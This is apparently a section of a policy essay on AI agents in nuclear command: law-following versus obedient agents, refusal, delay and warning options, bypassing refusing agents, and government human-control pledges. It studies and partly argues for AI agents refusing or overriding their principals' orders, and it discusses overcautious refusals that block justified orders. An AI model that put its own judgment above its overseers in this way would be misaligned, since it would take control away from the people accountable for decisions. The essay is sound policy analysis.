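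But fear also restrains people from obeying. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out that officials who carry out illegal orders may go to prison, and call the threat of prosecution a powerful check on them. A machine has no fear pushing it to obey or to refuse, so its behavior depends on what its designers build into it.

O'Keefe and colleagues distinguish two kinds of loyal agent. An "AI henchman" does whatever serves its principal and avoids breaking the law only when getting caught would hurt the principal. A law-following AI also serves its principal, but refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They worry most about henchmen in government. A leader who wants to become a dictator today needs soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse, and replacing them with henchmen would weaken that safeguard. In *AI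 Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore want governments to verify that an agent will obey the law, even when instructed not to, before giving it power.

AI systems have become much better at legal reasoning, so this idea is more practical than when Grimal and Pollard wrote. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that an OpenAI model from 2022 earned no better than a B on law school exams, while a successor earned several A+ grades in 2025. But a refusing agent also has to act on its knowledge of the law when a president tells it not to, which exams don't test.

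### Blocking the wrong order

Any agent that can refuse will sometimes refuse an order it should have carried out. The workshop proceedings describe this danger in ordinary combat, where an overcautious weapon might not engage a lawful target and leave allied soldiers exposed. Grimal and Pollard argue that malfunctions matter less in a machine that can only stop force than in one that can use it. That is true for the Never requirement, but a launch system that wrongly refuses to launch has failed the Always requirement completely.

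If reckless and justified orders are equally common, an agent that stops half of the reckless ones and one in 50 of the justified ones prevents 25 reckless launches for every justified launch it blocks. That looks worthwhile. Even if identical copies of the agent all refused together, an enemy would hardly risk a first strike for a one-in-50 chance of no retaliation.

However, an enemy that knew the refusal rule might be able to raise that chance. It could station missile launchers among apartment buildings, so that an agent weighing proportionality would decline to strike them, or plant false reports that a military base was full of refugees. Under Grimal and Pollard's version, it might only need to jam the radio, because an agent with doubts about a launch is supposed to wait for more information.

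Keeping the rule secret would help a little, but legislators and judges couldn't easily check a secret rule, and a spy might steal it. A better defense would be to switch off the agent's ability to refuse, but not its ability to warn, once several independent sources confirm that nuclear weapons have exploded on the country's territory. An enemy couldn't use the rule to escape retaliation for a nuclear attack, because the attack would disable the rule.

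Even with this defense, a president might answer one small strike, or an accidental explosion, by ordering the destruction of a whole country, and the agent would have to comply. Refusal would protect mainly against reckless first use, including retaliation for a false warning of attack. The country would also have to accept that some of its land-based missiles might not survive a real attack, which is easier if it has submarines at sea.

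### Changing or bypassing the agent

Grimal and Pollard's simplest remedy for an agent that wrongly disobeys is to reprogram it. In nuclear command, the person who decides that a refusal was wrong may be the president whose order the agent refused. Replacing a human officer who refuses takes time, but a government that kept an unrestricted copy of the agent might install it in minutes.

The Always requirement makes this problem worse because a launch system needs some way to bypass a broken agent, such as a manual procedure or a backup without the refusal rule. A president could use the same method to bypass an agent that was working properly.

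Governments have already shown that they will replace AI suppliers over restrictions on how their models are used. Some developers limit military uses, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have ruled out autonomous weapons. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to let its products be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. An appeals court upheld the decision two to one in September, taking seriously the Pentagon's worry that overly constrained models could shut down and make military operations fail. In August, a judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation as unlawful retaliation.

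*OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that if a model refused a task, the government would not force the company to make the model do it. Such a promise protects a refusal only while the government honors it, and the government could still buy another model.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest stronger protections. The law could require government agents to run only on chips that reject any agent not certified as law-following. Agents could also refuse to deal with uncertified agents. In a launch chain, the agent at a missile base would then ignore messages from an unrestricted replacement in the war room, so a president would have to change the whole chain to get around one refusal. A required waiting period for software changes would restore some of the delay that comes with replacing a general.

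All of these protections depend on a rule that the president can't waive. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could impose one. The president has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and an agent that rejected the president's interpretation might intrude on that authority.

### Choosing the law and finding the facts

Even a tamper-proof agent needs a legal standard for refusing orders, and lawyers disagree about whether using nuclear weapons is legal. The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion did not rule out every use. The British military manual says that no specific rule of international law prohibits nuclear weapons, and the US Navy's handbook says something similar. Whether a strike is legal therefore depends on how and where a state uses the weapon.

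States also differ on when a soldier may disobey. The United States recognizes a duty to refuse only manifestly unlawful orders. Germany expects its soldiers to reflect more on their orders, and its standard also covers human dignity and whether an order serves a military purpose. Grimal and Pollard find that an agent following the narrow American standard would let through any launch order that seemed legitimate, while one following the broadest standard would block almost every one. They prefer a standard in between, but concede that each state would probably choose whichever suited its existing practice.

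The executive branch can loosen the standard when the standard becomes inconvenient. Grimal and Pollard recall how the United States narrowed its definition of torture under President George W. Bush to justify harsh interrogations. They answer that military manuals may add detail to international law but must never weaken it. Someone still has to judge whether a manual has weakened the law.

The agent could judge for itself whether an order is lawful, but O'Keefe and colleagues warn that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They also consider having it predict what a court would decide. This would tie its decisions to a recognized authority, but many questions about the law that binds the executive never reach a court, and no court would review a nuclear launch in time. For disputes about the law that binds such agents, they suggest panels of judges drawn at random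 from around the country, so that no single judge could change the behavior of every agent at once.

Such a panel could consider hypothetical launch orders years before a crisis. The agent would then refuse only orders that almost any competent lawyer would condemn, such as an unprovoked attack on a city, and leave disputed cases to people. This is probably the most workable standard, but like the human duty to refuse, it gives little protection against retaliation ordered in response to a false alarm.

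The agent also needs facts. If its designers gave it the target list and population maps, an agent at a missile base could look up what a numbered plan would destroy, and so know more than today's crews. It still couldn't tell whether conventional weapons would have been enough or how much the strike would help in the war. According to the workshop proceedings, proportionality is hard to reduce to a calculation even with full information.

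Putting the refusing agent in the war room would solve much of this, since it could hear the president's reasons and see the warning data. For agents further down the chain of command, designers could add to the order a short statement of the facts behind it, for example that nuclear weapons have exploded on American soil. An agent on a submarine that could still pick up ordinary broadcasts from the supposedly destroyed cities would have reason to doubt the statement. A president could have a false statement sent, but someone in the war room would have to help.

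### Warning, asking, waiting and refusing

An agent can restrain its commander without refusing outright. Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, illustrate this with the My Lai massacre of 1968, when American soldiers murdered Vietnamese villagers. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed to protect some of the survivors and told his crew to shoot the soldiers if they fired on them. Probasco and Jang imagine a drone in his place. If it only gave advice, it would be a "coach" that the soldiers could ignore. A drone that also reported them to headquarters would be harder to ignore, and one that threatened to shoot would be an "enforcer".

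An agent that reports to headquarters could restrain a general or a submarine captain in the same way, but there is no headquarters above a president. The agent could alert another official instead, but this would stop a launch only if the launch required that official's consent.

The table compares four things an agent could do with a doubtful nuclear order.

| The agent's response | Failures it helps avoid | Failures that remain |
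|---|---|---|
| Reports its doubts, then obeys | Mistakes the leader would want to correct, such as a wrong target | A leader who insists on a reckless order |
| Asks for confirmation | Forged or garbled messages, and remarks that someone mistook for orders | A reckless order that the leader confirms; confusion if nobody answers |
| Delays | False alarms that soon clear up, and decisions made in anger | Reckless orders that outlast the delay; weapons lost while waiting |
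| Refuses | Reckless orders that the agent recognizes, even if the leader insists | Reckless orders that look lawful; justified orders it blocks by mistake |

The first response is compatible with perfect obedience and has almost no downside, so an obedient agent should always have it. It might also be more effective than it seems. The workshop proceedings suggest that designers could train agents to calm a person who asks them to break the law. Calming an angry president could work better than a flat refusal, which might only lead the president to look for another way to launch.

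Asking for confirmation is also compatible with obedience if the leader has approved the procedure in advance. In Bordne's disputed Okinawa story, the same command post sent the same codes twice, so asking for confirmation would have caught the false launch order only if the agent had asked a different source. The agent also needs a rule for what to do when nobody answers. If it launches, an enemy with a good forgery can trigger a launch by jamming the reply. If it holds fire, an enemy can prevent retaliation by destroying the command centers. In Grimal and Pollard's scenario, a submarine could keep trying to make contact, while a missile silo might not survive long enough to do so.

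A delay works even when the agent doesn't know what is wrong. Suppose half of all uncorrected false alarms come to light every five minutes. A ten-minute delay would prevent three-quarters of the mistaken launches, and an hour's delay would prevent all but about one in 4,000. The agent wouldn't have to settle disputed law or judge the president's state of mind.

A ten-minute delay is long for land-based missiles when an attack may be half an hour away, and a leader who thought the missiles were about to be destroyed would probably demand a way to cancel it. An hour's delay matters very little for submarines at sea. A leader could agree in advance to a fixed delay on submarine missiles as a condition of a valid order, and an obedient agent would enforce it even against a president who had changed his mind.

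## Which human steps existing rules and reform proposals protect

A machine built to refuse orders will refuse them only as long as its government wants it to. Several governments have also promised to keep people in the nuclear chain of command. Some of these promises cover only the leader who decides on nuclear use, while others also cover the people who carry out the decision.

### What the promises cover

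The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, makes the broadest American promise. It commits the United States to keeping a person involved in every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. That seems to include the analysts who assess a warning, the officers who write the launch message and the crews who act on it. The word "critical" weakens the promise, because an official who wanted to automate the missile silos could argue that sending the message is the critical action and that turning the keys is a formality.

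The United States, Britain and France used almost the same words in a joint paper for the United Nations that year, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025). Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, adds that the wording also appeared in the State Department's draft of an international declaration on military AI but was dropped in negotiations, and the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 60 of the 100 countries present adopted a nonbinding plan to keep human control "for all actions" concerning nuclear use, but China did not, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*.

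China did agree to something narrower two months later. When President Biden met President Xi Jinping in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). The American readout doesn't mention human control over executing that decision.

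People on both sides have since described the agreement as broader than that. Shanahan writes that it covers the "authorization or execution" of launches, and Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese research center, calls it a consensus that nuclear weapons should always be under human control. These broader descriptions might help a stronger norm develop. But a government that automated its launch crews could correctly say that the published American wording never ruled this out.

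A month after the Lima meeting, the US Congress passed a provision that does mention execution. Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, reprinted in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. One of the safeguards it lists is the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. "Positive" means that a person has to do something, rather than merely fail to object. Another safeguard is the validation of messages from command authorities, the step where a crew compares codes.

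Under Section 1638 as enacted, a president who has authorized a strike still needs at least one other person to act, unless the president personally carries out the launch. Summaries tend to miss this requirement. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, describes it as keeping "final authorization" under human control. A rule that did only that would add little to what Biden and Xi had said.

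The latest understanding, reached when President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, is also the vaguest. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that no major operation should start without a human involved, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In China's account, published in Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always stays under human control. Neither man's remarks, as reported, single out nuclear weapons. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that the two sides have not explained how the understanding will work.

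The table shows whether a government could comply with each text while a single leader gave orders to a fully automated execution chain.

| Text | Human steps covered | Would one leader and an automated chain comply? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Informing, making and executing the decision | No | Executive policy, which a later administration can drop |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision | Yes | Nonbinding political statement |
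| Section 1638, 2024 | Executing the president's decision | No | Statement of policy in a statute, with no penalty |
| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | Some human involvement in major military action | Probably | Spoken understanding without published terms |

### Why the decision alone is not enough

If a president typed a strike order into a terminal, one AI agent could confirm the president's identity, a second could write the launch message, and others at the missile bases could check the codes and fire. This arrangement would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement because a human would have made the decision, but it would remove every person who could have asked the president for a reason.

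A promise that only requires a human to decide on nuclear use is easy for a leader to keep because it protects the leader's own power. Few presidents want a machine to start a nuclear war without them. A promise that humans will also carry out the order restrains the leader, who then still needs other people's cooperation. A leader who distrusts the generals therefore has a motive to break the promise about execution but not the one about the decision. This may help explain why rival governments have found it easier to agree on human control of the decision.

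Breaking Defense (2025) carried a proposal to extend the Biden–Xi statement to the other nuclear powers, and noted that Britain and France had already made similar statements. Adding Russia, India and Pakistan would be a gain. But if everyone signed the Biden–Xi wording, Britain and France would be endorsing less than they promised in 2022. A better draft would start from the 2022 British and French wording.

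Even the stronger texts guarantee only that some person acts. Under Section 1638, a government could perhaps leave one technician in the war room to press a button when a light came on. The technician would be a human in the execution chain but not much of a check, with no knowledge of the order and no colleague to consult. None of the four texts requires that the person understand the order, have time to think or be free to object. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments need to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards, and they could start by requiring these three things.

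### What AI does in nuclear command now

No state is publicly known to have assigned AI to carry out nuclear launch orders. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. That assessment is more than a year old, and most of the relevant facts are secret. The Soviet Perimeter system automated part of the launch process decades earlier, but without anything like today's AI.

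AI is more likely to reach nuclear command through the information that leaders receive. In Section 1638, Congress said it saw opportunities for AI in securing early-warning and communications networks, planning, and modeling how the weapons behave. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", while leaving authority with humans. Shanahan worries as much about systems outside nuclear command. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks feed into them. An analyst might use a language model to summarize reports of enemy troop movements, and the summary might shape a briefing that reaches the president with no sign that AI was used.

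The Nuclear Posture Review's promise to keep a human in the loop for "informing" the president is already hard to interpret, because a human analyst who forwards a machine's summary is in the loop but may not have checked anything. Shanahan proposes that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The president would then at least know when to ask how an analyst knows something.

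A government can come to rely on AI for intelligence gradually, one useful tool at a time, but automating execution requires a deliberate choice, such as removing the crews from its missile silos. That makes a rule about execution easier for a government to apply to itself.

### Checking that a government has kept its promise

Foreign governments would find it much harder to tell whether a country is following the rule. Satellite images can show how many silos and submarines it has, but not whether a person or a program would launch the missiles. Inspectors could watch two officers at work in a launch capsule, but the host could switch to automatic launch after they left. Inspecting the software would help, but no nuclear power would willingly show a rival the code that controls its arsenal.

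Hardware might be a little easier to verify. If the circuit that starts a launch ran through a mechanical switch that only a hand could turn, inspectors could examine the switch without learning any codes. Rewiring every silo would take time and people, some of whom might reveal the change. A state could still build a hidden bypass, and the inspectors would learn nothing about the war room, where the people best able to question an order work.

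Diplomacy so far has given governments ways to communicate but not to verify what they are told. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. If an AI system did something alarming, such a channel could let one side explain before the other reacted, but it would help only if the explanation were believed. Progress with more countries has been slower. RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) reports that neither the United States nor China signed a declaration on military AI that 35 states supported in February.

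A government can review its own nuclear systems for ways a weapon could be used by mistake or without authority. The Nuclear Posture Review promised an independent fail-safe review of this kind, which Congress had ordered, of the safety, security and reliability of American nuclear weapons, NC3 and warning systems. A review that covered automation could look for any route from a computer to a launch that does not pass through a person. Where a route does include people, it could test whether they have the information and time to notice a bad order. Isabelle Williams objects that these reviews have assumed systems behave largely as designed. To meet that objection, reviewers would need to attack the AI systems as well as read their specifications.

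### Requiring a second person's consent

Keeping people at every step would not restore much of a check on reckless orders, because most of those people can't tell which orders are reckless. Several reformers would instead put the check close to the decision, where people know the most. Drozdenko (2022), in *Biden's Nuclear Posture Review Fails to Reduce the Nuclear Threat*, called for the United States to end sole authority and declare that it would never start a nuclear war.

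One alternative to sole authority is to require a second official's consent. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman consider military disobedience an unreliable safeguard. They proposed that before any first use of nuclear weapons, the defense secretary should certify that the order is genuine and the attorney general should certify that it is legal. This would work best against a president who acted in anger or confusion, or who ordered an obvious crime. It would help less if both officials had seen the same false warning as the president, and it would not apply to retaliation.

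A president can dismiss the defense secretary and the attorney general, and tends to appoint people who agree with him. The vice president would be a firmer check, because the president can't fire an elected official. But vice presidents are also chosen partly for loyalty, and one who expected to become president might have odd incentives.

In the earlier worked example, obedient agents under sole authority left a yearly chance of disaster of 1 in 1,000, all from the leader's reckless orders. If a second official would veto 30 percent of those orders, that chance falls to 0.7 in 1,000. This is lower than with the human chain, even when its officers would also stop 30 percent of reckless orders, because the agents eliminate unauthorized launches. Thirty percent is optimistic if most reckless orders come during an apparent attack, when the second official would be under the same pressure as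 the president.

Requiring a second official's consent weakens the Always requirement when that official can't be reached. If the official is out of reach 5 percent of the time, one justified order in 20 stalls. Naming three officials, any of whom could consent, would cut that to one in 8,000 if their absences were independent, but a single bomb on Washington could make all three unreachable at once. Choosing among the three would also make it easier for a president to get a bad order approved. If each would independently veto 30 percent of reckless orders, all three would veto the same one less than 3 percent of the time.

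A fixed order of succession avoids most of this problem. The president would have to ask the first official, and could turn to the next only if the first was dead or unreachable. A refusal would be final for that launch order.

Obedient agents would enforce a rule requiring a second official's consent better than people do. At present, if the official refused, the president could call the war room directly, and officers used to obeying the president might go along. If the definition of a valid order included two people's codes, agents would treat an order with only one code as invalid. This only works if the president can't change the definition alone, so changing it should require at least the same two people.

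### Asking a group

A larger group could be a stronger check. Wellerstein describes the choice between individual and group decisions as largely a trade between speed and deliberation, since one person can act within minutes while a group has to assemble, hear the evidence and agree. Nearly all nuclear-armed states leave the decision to one person. Russia's procedure involves three officials, though outsiders can't be sure how free the president's two colleagues are to refuse.

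How the group votes matters a great deal. Suppose each of five members would independently approve 70 percent of reckless orders and 95 percent of justified ones.

| Approvals needed | Reckless orders stopped | Justified orders stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 16% | 0.1% |
| All five | 83% | 23% |

A majority vote stops fewer reckless orders than one person with a veto would, because the members who would refuse are usually outvoted. Requiring all five members to agree stops most reckless orders, but it also blocks nearly a quarter of justified ones, which might tempt an enemy to attack. A government could require unanimity only for first use, where a blocked order is less likely to undermine deterrence of a nuclear attack.

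In practice, the members would not be independent, because they would hear the same briefing and a forceful president could persuade the doubters. The group might also be more aggressive than its leader, as Kennedy's advisers were in the Cuban missile crisis. A group should therefore be able to block a leader's order but not to issue one.

According to Blair, attempts to get everyone on the call have often failed, even in exercises. A group whose consent was required would need better communications than one that only advises, and perhaps a rule that some members always stay away from the capital.

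### Asking Congress

Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill in 2016 that would bar a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. It would be the strongest of these checks against a president launching a surprise attack, because the president would first have to persuade hundreds of members of Congress, in a process that would take days and that voters and allies would hear about.

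Later versions of the bill have a large gap, though, because they define a first strike as one made without the president determining that the enemy has already launched nuclear weapons. A president who believed a false alarm could make that determination sincerely, and a dishonest president could claim to have made it. If obedient agents carried out the order, someone would need to decide whether they should accept the president's word or check the warning data. If they accepted the president's word, the person the bill is meant to restrain would decide whether its restriction applied.

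The bill would not restrict retaliation for a real nuclear attack, so its drawback is that it could weaken threats to use nuclear weapons first. The Nuclear Posture Review considered a policy of never using them first, but rejected it because rivals are developing non-nuclear weapons that could do damage on a similar scale, and some allies are especially vulnerable to them. Requiring a vote is less restrictive than that policy, but an enemy that watched Congress debate a strike might hide its forces or attack before the vote. Supporters of the bill would reply that a nuclear first strike ought to be difficult, and that conventional forces could answer most of those non-nuclear attacks. The strength of the objection depends on whether there is a realistic case in which a nuclear first strike would be justified but would fail if delayed by a few days.

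Congress's authority to restrict the commander in chief in this way is also disputed. But under Feaver's principle that civilians have the right to be wrong, a vote in Congress is easier to defend than a general's refusal, because members of Congress are elected too.

### Deciding early and launching late

Consent rules do little about false alarms, because everyone asked to consent may believe the same warning. Delaying the response addresses that problem directly. James Winnefeld, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed in 2019 that the United States move from launching under attack to what he called "decide under attack". The president would decide on retaliation while the incoming missiles were still in the air, but the response would come later.

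This arrangement is attractive because it allows for both a real attack and a false alarm. If the attack is real and kills the president, the order has already gone out and the surviving forces can act on it. If the alarm is false, the president is alive and has working communications and time to cancel. An accidental nuclear explosion in the capital would be an exception, since it could kill the president without an attack. Obedient agents would suit the arrangement well because they would not fire early out of fear or ignore the cancellation.

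The United States seems able to accept this. The Nuclear Posture Review describes forces that can withstand a first attack and a posture that does not rely on launching before enemy missiles land. According to the review, the most plausible scenarios would allow "time for full deliberation." The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review* supports this but argues that the posture as a whole still leaves a president as little as ten minutes to decide. As long as the option to launch quickly exists, advisers may press the president to use it.

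Delay would mainly endanger the land-based missiles, some of which an enemy could destroy before they were launched. The submarines could still respond later, unless an enemy learned to find them. Shanahan warns that AI might eventually let a rival track submarines and mobile launchers continuously. Such tracking would give every country that relied on waiting a reason to return to quick launches, and it would weaken the case for delay at the same time as machines made quick launches easier.

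A delay would not stop a president who still wanted an unprovoked war the next day. A country worried about both dangers could require a second person's consent for first use and a delay for retaliation. Each requirement would then apply where it causes the least difficulty. A first strike rarely has to happen within minutes, so there is usually time to get consent, and retaliation would not depend on reaching a second official during an attack, when that is hardest.

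### The defense of sole authority

Defenders of sole authority have good replies to some of these criticisms. One person can respond quickly, and everyone knows whose order counts. If two people must agree, an enemy could try to prevent a launch by killing either one, and the armed forces would have another dispute to settle if the second official's authority were in doubt. Allies who rely on American protection may also doubt a threat that a cabinet member could veto.

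The argument from speed is weaker than it used to be if the Pentagon is right that a president would usually have time to deliberate. It applies mainly to a sudden large attack, which the narrower proposals exempt. The argument from clarity is stronger, though a written rule naming the second official and the successors would partly answer it.

Another common defense of sole authority, which Kehler and Kurtz both make, is that the president is surrounded by people who can ask questions, slow things down and refuse. Replacing those people with obedient agents would leave the president's legal power unchanged but remove what made it seem tolerable. Anyone who accepts sole authority for this reason should therefore object to the change, or want a second person's consent in exchange.
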